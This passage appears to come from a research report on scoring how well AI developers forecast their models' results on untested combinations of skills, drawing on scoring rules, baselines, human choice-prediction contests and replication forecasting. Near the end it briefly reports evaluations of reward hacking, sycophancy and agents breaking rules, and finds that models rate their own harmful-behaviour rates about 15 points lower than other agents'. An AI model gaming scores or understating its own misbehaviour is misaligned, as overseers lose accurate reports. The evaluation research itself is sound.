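Boeken and colleagues define the energy score as the expected distance between a whole pattern of outcomes drawn from the forecast and the actual pattern, minus half the expected distance between two patterns drawn from the forecast. For pass/fail cells, the distance between two patterns is the square root of the number of cells in which they differ. Lower scores are better, and no outcome can make the score infinite.

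The variogram score, which comes from weather forecasting, is based on differences within pairs. For pass/fail cells, it amounts to a Brier score on whether two cells will have different outcomes. It can't distinguish "both pass" from "both fail", so a forecaster who got every outcome backwards could still get a perfect score. The administrator should only use it alongside a score for single cells.

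| Score on the 15 red-herring cells | Independent forecasts of 50% | "All pass or all fail", and all 15 agree | "All pass or all fail", but one cell differs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average Brier score | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Joint log score (nats) | 10.4 | 0.69 | infinite |
| Energy score | 1.36 | 0.97 | 1.40 |
| Variogram score, average per pair | 0.25 | 0 | 0.13 |

Unrelated cells make the energy score worse at distinguishing the two forecasters. If the administrator computes it over all 200 drawn cells, and both forecasters enter 50 percent for the 185 cells unrelated to these 15, the expected scores are 4.997 for the independent forecaster and 4.994 for the better-informed one, because the distances are mostly due to the unrelated cells. The gap in the joint log score stays at 9.7 nats however many unrelated cells the draw includes. An administrator who prefers the energy score should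 compute it separately for each skill's cells and average the results.

A simpler option is to score pairs of drawn cells that share an ingredient. Each pair has four possible outcomes, from "both pass" to "both fail", and the administrator applies the log score to the forecaster's four probabilities. For two red-herring cells, independent forecasts of 50 percent lose 1.39 nats, while the correct joint forecast loses 0.69. The space contains about 10.4 million pairs that share a skill, so the forecaster would have to supply the probabilities through scenarios rather than by hand. The average over the drawn pairs is proper by the same argument as for single cells, provided that every such pair has a chance of being drawn. This chance is about 1 in 2,450 in a simple draw of 200 cells.

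### Drawing cells in groups

If the administrator wants to test knowledge about pairs of skills, it can adapt the idea of Osband and colleagues and draw related cells on purpose. It might pick 20 of the 780 pairs of skills at random, then 10 of the 38 cells that contain each pair. Every cell belongs to three pairs, so each is still equally likely to be drawn, and the average is still unbiased if a cell drawn twice counts twice.

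The draw should include cells from more than one pair, and the administrator should score them together. Osband and colleagues prove that with a single point, a forecaster who wrongly believes that everything rises and falls together can get the best possible joint score. Adding cells from a second, unrelated pair exposes the mistake.

Drawing cells in groups, as DROP did with questions, makes the average score less precise when scores within a group are correlated. If that correlation is 0.2, the standard error for this space rises from 0.014 to about 0.024. It seems best to use a simple draw for the average score and a smaller grouped draw for the joint score.

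A stratified draw is useful when some cells matter more than others. The administrator divides the space into non-overlapping groups, called strata, and draws a set number of cells from each. Suppose a failure would do the most harm in 494 of the cells, or 5 percent. A simple draw of 200 would include about 10 of them, too few to measure well how accurately the developer forecasts there. If the administrator instead draws 100 of the 494 and 100 of the other 9,386, the standard error for those 494 falls from 0.063 to 0.018, while the standard error for the whole space rises only from 0.014 to 0.019.

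To get the average for the whole space, the administrator has to weight the two groups at 5 and 95 percent. It should also draw at least two cells from each stratum. If it draws only one, two cells from the same stratum never appear together, so the forecaster's claims about whether they pass and fail together don't affect its score.

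## How much predictive structure a forecaster must show

Forecasting all 9,880 cells well may require very little knowledge. Suppose the model manages each skill with a fixed probability, whatever other skills the text has to contain. The best forecast for every cell then follows from 40 numbers, one for each skill. A forecaster who has measured those numbers will score well on thousands of combinations that nobody has run, without knowing anything about how skills interact. The administrator therefore has to measure how well such simple forecasts score before it can judge whether a developer's score is impressive.

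### Single skills, pairs and triples

If skills act independently, their success probabilities multiply. A model that manages red herrings 90 percent of the time, metaphor 80 percent and modus ponens 70 percent will then manage all three in about 50 percent of its attempts (0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 ≈ 0.50). This product rule is one form of the additive baseline, because its logarithm is a sum with one term for each skill.

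A forecast that ignores interactions will be wrong on the cells where they occur. If metaphor and modus ponens interfere with each other, for example, the model might pass only 10 percent of the cells that contain both. A forecast of 0.50 for those cells then has an expected Brier score of 0.4² + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.25, while the correct forecast of 0.10 scores 0.09. But the pair occurs in only 38 cells, so knowing about it improves a forecaster's average over the whole space by about 0.0006, far too little to detect in a draw of 200. Roughly 50 of the 780 pairs would have to interact this strongly for that knowledge to improve the average by 0.03.

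With three skills per cell, there can be 40 single effects, 780 pair effects and 9,880 triple effects. These counts overlap, because a skill's effect is partly the average effect of its pairs. With the overlap removed, describing an arbitrary pattern of pass rates takes 9,880 numbers: 1 for the overall rate, 39 for single skills, 740 for pairs and 9,100 for triples. If pass rates varied from cell to cell with no pattern, single skills would account for about 0.4 percent of the variation, pairs for 7.5 percent and triples for 92 percent. Nobody could forecast such a model without running nearly every cell. The test is informative only for models between this extreme and complete independence.

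Whether a result counts as an interaction also depends on the rule for combining single effects. For the three skills above, multiplying the rates gives 0.50, taking the lowest gives 0.70, and averaging them gives 0.80. Biologists face the same choice when they predict how a cell will respond after they alter two genes at once. *Systema*, a framework for testing such predictions, averages the results for the two genes, while other researchers add the two changes.

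A general shortfall is easy to mistake for rich structure. For example, the LLaMA model that Zhao and colleagues trained only on single skills scored 87 percent on single skills. The product rule therefore implies about 66 percent on sets of three, but the model scored only 5 percent. Multiplying every forecast by the same small factor would correct the average without any knowledge of particular combinations. The administrator should therefore fit the baseline's overall level to some executed three-skill cells. Otherwise a forecaster could beat the baseline just by knowing that sets of three are generally harder than the product rule predicts.

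### Baselines, from the overall rate to interpolation

The least demanding baseline is to forecast the model's overall pass rate in every cell. This scores 0.25 if the model passes half of all cells and 0.0475 if it passes 95 percent. A forecaster who does better has some idea of where the model is weak, but that idea may be as simple as "it can't do modus ponens".

To beat the additive baseline, a forecaster usually has to know something about how skills combine, but it could also win by measuring the single skills more carefully than the administrator did. With five runs per skill, a measured rate near one half has a standard error of 22 percentage points. At one cent a run, the administrator can afford to run each skill 100 times, for a total of $40, and reduce the standard error to 5 points.

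A pairwise baseline adds an effect for each of the 780 pairs, and these effects have to be estimated from executed cells that contain only three pairs each. Fitting k numbers to n cells by ordinary least squares inflates the expected squared error by a factor of roughly n/(n − k). Suppose the additive forecast would score 0.20 and the pairwise forecast 0.16 if both used exactly the right numbers. With 2,000 executed cells, the fitted additive baseline scores about 0.204 and the fitted pairwise baseline about 0.262, which is worse than entering 50 percent everywhere. The pairwise baseline has a lower expected error than the additive one only after about 3,700 executed cells, though methods that shrink poorly supported effects towards zero need fewer. A forecaster who beats a good pairwise baseline either knows about whole triples or knows more about the pairs than can be learned from the executed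 cells alone.

The hardest baseline to beat is usually interpolation from as many executed cells as the forecaster had. Each cell has 111 neighbours that share two of its three skills. A program that has run 988 cells, a tenth of the space, will have run about 11 of those neighbours. It can predict the cell's result by averaging theirs, giving more weight to neighbours whose third skill is similar to the cell's own. A forecaster who does better has used something besides the data, such as an explanation of why the model fails or a better sense of which cells are alike.

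Knowing which cases are similar can improve forecasts a great deal. *The Delta Gap* (2026) predicted the effect of altering a gene by averaging the known effects of apparently similar alterations, and scored 0.211 on a measure where higher is better. When the similar alterations were chosen using the true answers, the score rose to 0.592 with the same set of known effects to choose from.

The administrator can't check how many cells the forecaster ran, and the forecaster has a reason to understate the number because interpolating from fewer cells gives a weaker baseline. The administrator could run the interpolation on 500 cells, then 1,000, then 2,000, leaving out the drawn cells, and report how many it takes to match the forecaster's score. Running 2,000 cells costs $20 at one cent each. At $300 each, neither side is likely to have run many, and the additive baseline may be the strongest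 one available.

### Deep learning against simple addition

Elaborate methods can predict less accurately than the additive baseline. Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025) found this when they tested seven deep-learning models in *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*. They used data from a line of cancer cells in which other researchers had increased the activity of 100 genes one at a time, and of 124 pairs of genes together, and measured how the activity of the other genes changed.

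The researchers trained each deep-learning model on all 100 single results and 62 of the pairs, then used it to predict the other 62 pairs. They repeated this with five random splits and measured errors over the 1,000 most active genes. Their additive baseline, which uses no data on pairs, adds the results for genes A and B and subtracts the result for untreated cells, all on a logarithmic scale. All seven models had substantially larger errors than this baseline.

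Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues also tested whether the models could identify interactions, which they defined as departures from the additive prediction too large to be noise. They found 5,035 interactions among 124,000 possible ones (124 pairs times 1,000 measured genes), or about 4 percent. None of the models identified them better than a "no change" baseline, which always predicts that altering the two genes has no effect. That baseline departs from the additive prediction wherever the single effects are large, which amounts to predicting that the two genes dampen each other. Such dampening occurred in 2.3 percent of all values, compared with 0.6 percent for mutual reinforcement. The deep-learning models also mostly predicted dampening, and their rare predictions of reinforcement were usually wrong.

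For single genes that were absent from training, a linear model that had first learned from a separate set of similar experiments consistently beat all the other methods. In two of the three tests, those earlier experiments used a different cell line. This approach resembles a forecaster running an earlier AI model on every combination in the space and adjusting the results.

Some researchers dispute that deep learning failed. *Deep Learning-Based Genetic Perturbation Models Do Outperform Uninformative Baselines on Well-Calibrated Metrics* attributes such negative results largely to the accuracy measures used. *Diversity by Design* (2025) proposes measures that score each model relative to a deliberately bad baseline and a very good one. *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data*, a review, describes the question as unresolved.

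Later results on single genes are mixed. On one dataset, *The Delta Gap* again found that a simple linear baseline beat every deep model it tested. Panagopoulos, Omidi and colleagues (2026), in *A Pitfall in the Evaluation of Gene Perturbation Models*, compared eight methods on six datasets. The best was a random forest, which averages many decision trees and is neither deep nor linear, supplied with a public catalogue of what each gene does. They also found that the winner can depend on the measure. Counting as many as 4,000 genes instead of 50 changed the winner in 86.7 percent of evaluations under one measure, but in at most a third under the other three.

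The result for pairs comes from a single dataset, and 62 pairs is not much to learn interactions from. An AI developer can often run many more combinations. Still, comparing the seven models only with one another would not have shown that addition did better than the best of them. The dispute is also a good reason for an administrator to fix the baselines along with the scoring rule before the forecasts arrive.

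### Skill score, noise floor and completeness

Weather forecasters commonly report accuracy relative to a baseline as a skill score:

skill score = 1 − (forecaster's score / baseline's score)

A forecaster who equals the baseline gets a skill score of 0, and one who does worse gets a negative score. A Brier score of 0.14 against an additive baseline of 0.20 gives a skill score of 0.30.

A skill score of 1 would require perfect forecasts, which are impossible if the model sometimes passes a cell and sometimes fails it. Even a forecaster who knew each cell's exact pass probability p would expect an average score equal to the average of p(1 − p), called the noise floor. The administrator can estimate this floor by running each drawn cell twice. Two runs disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), so the estimate is half the share of cells in which they disagree. If they disagree in 10 of 200 cells,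 the estimate is 0.025. *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (Liang, 2025) describes a similar method for laboratory data, in which researchers record many outcomes for each test case and use the best single prediction for each case as the limit of what anyone could achieve.

Completeness measures how much of the possible improvement a forecaster achieves:

completeness = (baseline's score − forecaster's score) / (baseline's score − noise floor)

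Suppose the model in the running example passes half of all cells and the baselines score as above. The results below are measured from the overall rate.

| Forecast | Expected Brier score | Skill score | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall rate | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| Additive | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| Pairwise, with the right numbers | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.40 |
| Forecaster | 0.14 | 0.44 | 0.49 |
| Exact pass probabilities | 0.025 | 0.90 | 1 |

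The forecaster's completeness falls from 0.49 to 0.34 if the administrator measures it from the additive baseline instead, so a completeness figure means little without its baseline. For comparison, Liang reports that economic models are nearly complete in several simple settings, such as predicting what people would pay for a two-prize lottery. A leading model of how people learn in a repeated game was only about 30 percent complete.

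### Restrictiveness

A theory can fit data well because it is right or because it could have fitted almost anything. To tell these apart, Fudenberg, Gao and Liang (2020), in *How Flexible is that Functional Form?*, invent random data and measure how well the theory can fit them. For one invented pattern f, let d(theory, f) be the theory's error after choosing its best settings, and d(naive, f) the error of a naive rule. Then

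restrictiveness = average over many patterns f of d(theory, f) / d(naive, f)

Restrictiveness is 0 for a theory that can fit anything and 1 for a theory that fits invented patterns no better than the naive rule. Prospect theory, a leading account of how people choose between gambles, is nearly complete on real data about lotteries with two prizes. But according to Liang, its restrictiveness there is only 0.28, so its good fit may partly reflect flexibility, even though the version tested has three adjustable parameters.

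By this standard the additive baseline is very restrictive. If the invented patterns are pass rates with no structure, its restrictiveness over the 9,880 cells is about 0.996, because single skills can account for only 0.4 percent of the variation. The pairwise baseline's restrictiveness is 0.92. If a rule as restrictive as the additive baseline predicts the model's pass rates with error close to the noise floor, the effects of skills on those pass rates are close to additive.

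A forecast table, by contrast, has 9,880 free entries and can express any pattern. This flexibility does no harm, because the forecaster fills in the table before seeing the outcomes. Flexibility matters more in the method that turns executed cells into forecasts. In *Could It Have Fit Anything?*, Fudenberg, Gao and You (2026) extend restrictiveness to such methods, including language models that receive data and write a prediction program. They invent a pattern, give the method n noise-free examples and measure its error on new cases. Restrictiveness at n is the method's average error divided by a baseline's average error.

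Their main test concerned certainty equivalents, the sure amounts that people value as much as a given lottery. They invented 100 patterns in which a better lottery was never worth less than a worse one. To measure completeness, they used 4,459 real answers from 179 people. In one set-up, Claude Sonnet 5.5 wrote a program directly, with almost no reasoning beforehand. In another, it could first run code on the data for up to 20 rounds.

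| Method | Restrictiveness, n = 50 | n = 100 | n = 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prospect theory, three settings | 0.127 | 0.123 | 0.123 |
| Prospect theory, two settings | 0.586 | 0.584 | 0.582 |
| Sonnet 5.5, direct answer | 0.167 | 0.328 | 0.389 |
| Sonnet 5.5, running code | 0.073 | 0.025 | 0.016 |

The two language-model set-ups predicted people's real answers about equally well, with completeness of 0.988 when the model answered directly and 0.989 when it could run code, although the set-up that ran code could have fitted nearly any pattern. The two-setting version of prospect theory came close to both. When Sonnet answered directly, it mostly wrote programs in the style of economic theory (92 percent of the time at n = 100, compared with 10 percent when it could run code). Restrictiveness depends heavily on the set-up as well as the model. With more reasoning, the restrictiveness of the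 direct answers fell sharply to 0.087, while their completeness stayed at 0.988. The completeness figures need some caution because the real answers are public and the language model may have seen them in training.

High restrictiveness is harder to interpret than low restrictiveness, because it may mean that a method rules patterns out or only that it learns badly from the examples. Flexibility didn't guarantee good predictions. An automated search over machine-learning scripts was more flexible than three-setting prospect theory, but its completeness was only 0.742.

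An administrator could test a developer's forecasting program by giving it results for 500 cells from invented models and checking how well it predicts the rest. If it predicts well for almost any invented model, its success on the real one probably comes from the executed cells. If it predicts well only for models that resemble the real one, the developer has built some correct knowledge into it.

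These two measures don't settle the common case in which one theory is more complete and another is more restrictive, as Cueva (2026) points out in *Theory as Data Compression*. Cueva proposes a single criterion that adds together a theory's misfit on the actual data and a penalty for the range of data it could have fitted. He tested it on simulated choices generated by one of two theories with two settings each. When the less flexible theory had produced the data, his criterion picked it 99 percent of the time, while cross-validation, which repeatedly holds out part of the data and predicts it from the rest, picked it only 68 percent of the time. The right theory can therefore lose a contest of predictions when data are scarce and noisy. This matters much more if the administrator wants to know whose explanation is correct than if it only wants good forecasts.

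### The choice prediction competitions

The closest precedent for the whole protocol studied people instead of an AI model. In 2008 Ido Erev, Eyal Ert and Alvin Roth ran three competitions in predicting how students choose between a sure amount of money and a gamble. In one problem, a student could take 7.7 sheqels for certain or a gamble with a 92 percent chance of paying 8.0 sheqels and 0.8 otherwise. Competitors predicted the share of students who took the gamble.

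*A Choice Prediction Competition* (Erev, Ert and colleagues, 2010) describes a contest in which a random generator produced 60 estimation problems and 60 competition problems from the same distribution. About a third of the problems had a rare high prize and about a third had a rare low one. The organisers ran the estimation problems with 160 students in March 2008 and published the results, along with several baseline programs. In May they ran the competition problems with 160 other students, but they did not look at the results until 2 September, the day after the deadline for entries.

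Each entry was a program with fixed settings that read a problem and returned the predicted share of risky choices. Fourteen teams entered 23 models. Accepting programs was safe here, since no program can contain a copy of the students. The winners' main prize was co-authorship of the paper.

The three competitions differed in how students learned about the gambles. In the description condition, they read the prizes and probabilities and chose once. In the sampling condition, they tried both options as often as they liked before choosing once. In the repeated condition, they chose 100 times and saw the payoff after each choice.

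The organisers ranked entries by mean squared distance (MSD), the average squared difference between predicted and observed shares. To make MSD easier to interpret, they converted it into an equivalent number of observations (ENO), the number of people one would have to observe on a problem to predict the population's share as accurately as the model does.

The observed share from n people differs from the population's share by chance, with an average squared error of S²/n, where S² is the variance of individual choices within a problem. The MSD includes this error, so the model's own squared error is MSD − S²/n. An experiment with m people has a squared error of S²/m. Setting the two equal and solving for m gives

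ENO = S² / (MSD − S²/n)

In the description condition, S² was 0.1636 and n was 20, so chance contributed 0.0082 to every MSD. The organisers' best baseline was a stochastic version of prospect theory, in which the probability of taking the gamble rises gradually with its advantage. Its MSD was 0.0102, which leaves 0.0020 after subtracting the contribution of chance. Dividing S² by this remainder gives 80.99 with unrounded values. An experiment would therefore need more than 80 people on every problem to predict better than this baseline.

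| Description condition | MSD, estimation problems | MSD, competition problems | Published ENO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stochastic prospect theory (organisers' baseline) | 0.0116 | 0.0102 | 80.99 |
| Logistic regression (winner) | 0.0099 | 0.0126 | 56.36 |
| Variant of stochastic prospect theory (second) | 0.0141 | 0.0133 | 31.95 |
| Prospect theory with aspiration levels (third) | 0.0088 | 0.0165 | 19.66 |
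| Deterministic prospect theory (baseline) | 0.0930 | 0.0837 | 2.16 |
| Harvard students' intuition | | 0.1149 | 1.88 |

Two of the published ENOs do not match the MSDs beside them. For the winner, the formula gives 37.0 instead of the published 56.36, which would still have been enough to win. For the students, it gives 1.53, and the published 1.88 is probably the median of separate values for the 32 students. High ENOs are also very sensitive to small errors in the MSD. If the best baseline's MSD had been 0.001 higher, its ENO would have dropped from 81 to 54.

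The deterministic version of prospect theory always predicts that everyone will make the same choice. It picked the majority's choice in 93 percent of the competition problems, almost as often as the stochastic version (95 percent), yet its predictions were equivalent to only about two observations. It made the same prediction whether 75 percent of people took the gamble or all of them did. Yes/no forecasts from a developer would also fail to show this difference.

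A good fit to the estimation problems was a poor guide to success on the new ones. Of the five programs in the table, the third-placed entry fitted the estimation problems best, but the first two entries did better on the new problems. Similarly, a forecaster's record on its own executed cells can't replace a test on combinations drawn after it commits its forecasts.

The Harvard students first played every competition problem for real money, and the organisers paid them for accurate predictions. In 97 percent of the problems, their average prediction was still closer to 50 percent than the true share was. In one problem, 10 percent of students had taken a gamble that could only leave them worse off than the sure option, and the average prediction was 34 percent.

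Stochastic prospect theory predicted choices well only when people read the odds. In the two conditions where people learned from experience, the same program had ENOs of 2.34 and 2.19, worse than the 5.42 and 6.75 for predicting 50 percent every time. People seem to give rare outcomes too much weight when they read about them and too little when they learn from experience. A program's score on one space of problems may therefore be a poor guide to its score on another, even when the same generator produces the gambles.

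ENO also applies to AI models that vary from run to run. With one run per cell, MSD is the average Brier score and S² is the noise floor. If the floor is 0.16 and a forecaster scores 0.18, its ENO is 0.16/(0.18 − 0.16) = 8, so its forecast for a cell is as good as eight runs. ENO is also the weight to give the forecast when combining it with new data. If the forecast is 0.7 and two new runs both fail, the best estimate is (8 × 0.7 + 0)/10 = 0.56. ENO is less useful when the model is consistent. With a floor of 0.025 and a score of 0.14, ENO is only 0.22, because one run nearly settles what the model does and hardly any forecast is as informative.

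### Setting a pass mark

A fixed Brier score is a poor pass mark because its difficulty depends on the space. If the model passes 95 percent of cells, anyone can meet a mark of 0.14 by entering 95 percent everywhere, but no honest forecaster could meet it in a space with a noise floor of 0.16. The administrator could instead require the forecaster to cover a set share of the distance from the additive baseline to the noise floor. In the running example, a mark of 0.14 corresponds to 34 percent of that distance. The administrator must publish the required share before the forecasts, but can calculate the mark from the drawn cells afterwards.

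This stops working when the distance is small. If the additive baseline scores 0.03 and the floor is 0.025, sampling error can easily exceed the difference. The administrator can detect this in the trial that decides how many skills go into a cell, and can then choose harder combinations if it wants to test knowledge of interactions. A regulator may be happy with the result as it is, since it largely wants to know whether the model is easy to predict, and a model whose behaviour follows from 40 numbers is.

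Even in a space with plenty of structure, the forecaster should beat the baseline by more than chance could easily produce. That means a lead of about 0.018, given the standard error of 0.009 for two forecasters scored on the same cells.

It is harder to say how large a share to demand, but the competitions suggest some restraint. In two of the three, no entrant beat the organisers' best baseline, although entrants had its program and five months to improve on it. In the repeated condition, the winner had an ENO of 32.50 and the baseline 47.22. An entrant beat the baseline only in the sampling condition, with an ENO of 25.92 against 15.23. A rule that the developer must beat the best known method would have failed the winners of the other two competitions. An administrator could calibrate the pass mark by first running the protocol on older models, with several teams whose knowledge of those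 models the administrator has other reasons to trust.

Chan's control-group standard would compare the developer with other forecasters as well as with statistical baselines. The administrator could give outside experts the same list of cells and a fixed number of runs, and have them commit their tables before the same draw. Unlike a statistical baseline, which uses only the results it is given, the experts can also draw on their knowledge of how language models tend to behave. If the developer does no better than the experts, its inside knowledge of the model has added little to its forecasts.

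The choice of people matters as much as the choice of a baseline. Nearly every entry could have beaten a control group like the Harvard students. The group's members need relevant experience, time to study the model and a reward for accuracy, so this standard is much more expensive than a formula.

A control group also can't replace an absolute requirement. If the experts score 0.24, the developer scores 0.21 and the noise floor is 0.025, the developer has clearly beaten the experts but still can't predict its model. If both score 0.04, the developer has shown no special insight, but the model is predictable, which should probably matter more to a regulator deciding on release. The regulator could therefore base release on how far the developer's score is from the noise floor, and use the control group to judge how much the developer itself understands.

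## How well unseen cases have been forecast so far

How demanding a pass mark can be depends on how well anyone can forecast cases that nobody has run. The choice prediction competitions covered 60 problems each. A much larger precedent is SCORE (Systematizing Confidence in Open Research and Evidence), a programme funded by DARPA, the US military's research agency. People and machines forecast whether about 3,000 published findings in the social and behavioural sciences would replicate, meaning that a new study of the same question, with new data, would show the same effect. Other researchers then tested a small share of the findings.

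### Three thousand research claims

Two projects collected forecasts from people. *Are replication rates the same across academic fields?* (Gordon, Viganola and colleagues, 2020) describes one, Replication Markets, in which participants assessed about 300 claims a month from mid-2019 to mid-2020. They answered surveys and traded contracts whose payoff depended on the replications, so a contract's price served as a forecast. In the other, repliCATS, groups discussed each claim before giving estimates.

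*Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (Center for Open Science, 2026) reports that the repliCATS forecasts were right 76 percent of the time and the Replication Markets forecasts 78 percent. Each figure comes from the measure on which that method scored highest. The projects checked their forecasts against 37 high-powered replications, so the percentages seem to correspond to 28 and 29 correct forecasts, each with a standard error of about 7 percentage points.

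*Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) reports that 49.3 percent of the 164 papers tested in the programme replicated, so someone who always forecast failure would have been right about half the time. People did better than that, though the Center for Open Science says expert predictions were modestly related to the programme's measures of repeatability. A separate study, *Using prediction markets and forecasting surveys to predict 28 replication outcomes* (Chandrashekar, Viganola and colleagues, 2026), gives a similar impression, with a correlation of 0.43 between market prices and outcomes (95 percent interval 0.07 to 0.69).

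In August 2019, 226 participants expected on average that 49 percent of claims would replicate, which is almost exactly the share of papers that did. They could have got this right without insight into any particular claim, because earlier replication projects had found similar rates. Similarly, a forecaster who knows only a model's overall pass rate could predict the rate across unseen combinations without knowing which ones the model will pass.

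The result also depends on what counts as replicating. For the forecasts, a replication succeeded if it found an effect in the original direction that was statistically significant at the 5 percent level. *Investigating the replicability* compares 13 criteria, under which the replication rate ranges from 28.6 to 74.8 percent. If the organisers had chosen the criterion after seeing the results, they could have made almost any set of forecasts look good or bad.

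Machines did worse than people at forecasting which findings would replicate. None of SCORE's three automated methods, which tried to predict human experts' judgments of a finding, was consistently effective. *Innovations in machine assessment of replicability* (Rajtmajer, Balaji and colleagues, 2026) reports that they matched the distribution of human judgments modestly well but couldn't tell findings that replicated from findings that didn't. The Center for Open Science later ran a contest for such systems. In the first round, 10 teams forecast 132 claims, and none beat a Brier score of 0.25, which is the score for answering 50 percent on every claim. In the second, with 15 teams and 130 claims, every team's best model beat it. The claims had probably not become easier, since the center's *Predicting Replicability Challenge Round 2 Results* gives similar replication rates for the two rounds,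 52 and 55 percent. Still, 0.25 is a low bar, and counting only each team's best model makes it more likely that some beat it by luck.

Gordon and colleagues say that about 5 percent of the claims were to be replicated, but they don't give a rule for choosing them, and the Center for Open Science's announcement doesn't include one either. If the choice was random, the accuracy figures of 76 and 78 percent apply to all 3,000 claims, within sampling error. But a replication needs money, participants and a willing team, so the choice may have favoured studies that are easier to repeat, such as a ten-minute questionnaire rather than a twenty-year study of families. Suppose that half of the claims are easy to repeat, and that forecasters are right about 80 percent of those and 60 percent of the others. Their hit rate across all the claims would be 70 percent, but the programme would report 80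 percent if replicators took on only the easy ones.

A random draw would not entirely solve this, because some replications never finish. According to the Center for Open Science's *Predicting Replicability Challenge Round 3 Results*, teams forecast 46 claims in the contest's last round, but only 41 of them had completed replications.

Forecasters who can guess which claims are impractical to test also have little reason to think hard about them. Gordon and colleagues describe a method that avoids this problem, which Replication Markets used in its first survey. The method compares each person's answer with a noisy guess at the outcome, built from other people's answers, and corrects for the bias in that guess. Every answer can therefore earn a reward, even if nobody observes the outcome. An administrator testing an AI model rarely needs this method, because they can run any cell on their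 list for roughly the same price.

### Forecasts made without running the model

Some forecasts of AI results use only a written description of the test. In *Anticipatory Evaluation of Language Models*, Park, Mendes and colleagues (2026) collected 2,290 published results from benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. For each result, they described the task, the data and the prompting method without giving the benchmark's name or any results, then asked language models to predict the score from 0 to 100.

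On papers from 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5 was off by 14.6 points on average. Predicting the average of all the test scores every time gives an error of 23.0, and the better of two conventional statistical methods had an error of 21.2. Six graduate students and a professor, all specialists in the field, each predicted 20 scores from the same descriptions. Their average error was 19.6 points, compared with 13.6 for GPT-5 on the same items.

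Looking up a published score invalidates such a test, just as running the model does. When Park and colleagues gave GPT-5 its ordinary web search, an audit found that it could identify the source paper about 70 percent of the time, so they built a search tool that excluded those papers. They also had GPT-5 forecast 79 results from papers so new that search engines had not indexed them. Its average error was 15.0 points without search and 14.0 with it, compared with 25.5 for predicting the average score. Looked-up or memorised answers therefore probably don't explain its success.

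An error of 14 points is still large for deciding whether a model is safe to release. The forecasts are also for averages over whole benchmarks, so someone could correctly predict that a model will pass 60 percent of cells without knowing which ones.

*Strangers to Themselves* comes closer to forecasting individual cells. It covers nine evaluations, 12 models and 15 prediction methods. Each evaluation has many conditions, such as one exam subject in a test of sycophancy, and each method predicts the rate of the behaviour in each condition. The table gives the average correlation between predicted and measured rates for seven of the methods.

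| What the forecast used | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| The model's answer about itself, given a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The same, given its measured rates in other conditions | 0.19 |
| Another model's answer, given those same rates | 0.28 |
| The model's answer about itself, given the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| Its answer about AI agents in general, given the exact questions | 0.28 |
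| Runs of the model on similar, newly written scenarios | 0.14 |
| The average measured behaviour of other models | 0.53 |

The best method ignores the model under test and assumes that it behaves like the others. This works well where models are alike. The correlation was 0.89 for reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored) and 0.83 for capability, but −0.09 on one of the two tests of whether agents break their rules. The paper estimates that only about 4 percent of the reliably measurable variation in capability was particular to the model, compared with about 97 percent at the other extreme, in the tests of agents. An administrator who wants to know whether a developer understands a particular model should therefore choose behaviours on which models differ, because on the others a developer could do well by forecasting a typical model.

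Asking the model about itself adds a bias. When models had only a description, they gave rates about 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general on behaviours where a high rate is harmful. Correlation doesn't penalise this bias, because it measures only whether the forecasts rise and fall with the outcomes. Forecasts that are 15 points too low in every condition can still have a correlation of 1. The Brier score would penalise the bias, which matters to a regulator who cares how often a model misbehaves as well as where.

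### Forecasts from related runs

A forecaster in the protocol may run the model on some cells and use the results to predict the others. Two rows of the table suggest that this can be difficult. Seeing the model's measured rates in other conditions helped only moderately. Running the model on newly written scenarios of the same kind was the most expensive of the 15 methods and produced a correlation of just 0.14, though it reached 0.56 on a test of harmful behaviour by agents. If differences in wording matter this much, a developer's informal experience with similar prompts may also be a poor guide. Neighbouring cells in the running example should be more useful, since they share two of three skills and the same prompt template.

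Training a forecaster on many runs of one model can work much better. *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task* trains copies of the model to predict how consistent its repeated answers are and how much less likely an answer becomes without a given part of the prompt. The second prediction resembles estimating how much a single ingredient contributes. The researchers measured the true values by running the model ten times on each prompt and, for the second prediction, ten times on each shortened version.

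They scored the forecasts with Spearman's correlation, which measures how closely the order of the forecasts matches the order of the outcomes. For a small model called Qwen3.5-2B, the trained forecaster scored 0.74 on repeated answers, compared with 0.22 for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and 0.27 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. On removed parts, the trained forecaster scored 0.65, compared with 0.42 for GPT-5.4 and 0.52 for Claude Opus 4.6.

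But all three had first read a complete run of the model on the prompt, including its reasoning and answer, so in the protocol that cell would already have been executed. A version that saw only the prompt is a better guide to how well a forecaster can do on unrun cells. For a second model, OLMo-3-7B-Think, that version's correlations were 0.35 on repeated answers and 0.57 on removed parts, roughly 60 to 80 percent of the full version's 0.57 and 0.72.

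A change of subject hurt more. The researchers trained forecasters on two sets of problems and tested them on a third.

| Forecasting repeated answers on a new set of problems | No training on the new set | Up to about 600 training steps on it |
|---|---|---|
| Checking facts against Wikipedia | 0.242 | 0.539 |
| Logic problems | 0.005 | 0.438 |
| Mathematical word problems | 0.118 | 0.193 |

The forecaster for logic problems did no better than chance when it had no examples from the new set. A developer that has run many cells with one group of skills can't assume that its forecasts will hold for another group.

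Forecasts of training runs similarly depend on closely related cases. During training, developers track a model's loss, which measures its prediction errors, and in reinforcement learning its reward. In *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) gave forecasters the first 20 percent of a run's loss or reward curve, along with the run's settings and code, and asked them to predict the rest. Their benchmark has 682 real runs. They report a skill score that compares forecasts with a baseline of repeating the last value seen.

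On loss curves, GPT-5.6 Sol had a skill score of 0.66 and Claude Opus 5 scored 0.65. LC-PFN, a curve-fitting program given no information about the experiment, scored 0.62. On the noisier reward curves, Claude Opus 5 scored highest at 0.43, while the best curve fitter in the main comparison scored 0.13. All methods lost most of their skill on sparsely recorded runs that volunteers had put online, and none reliably detected when a run was about to fail.

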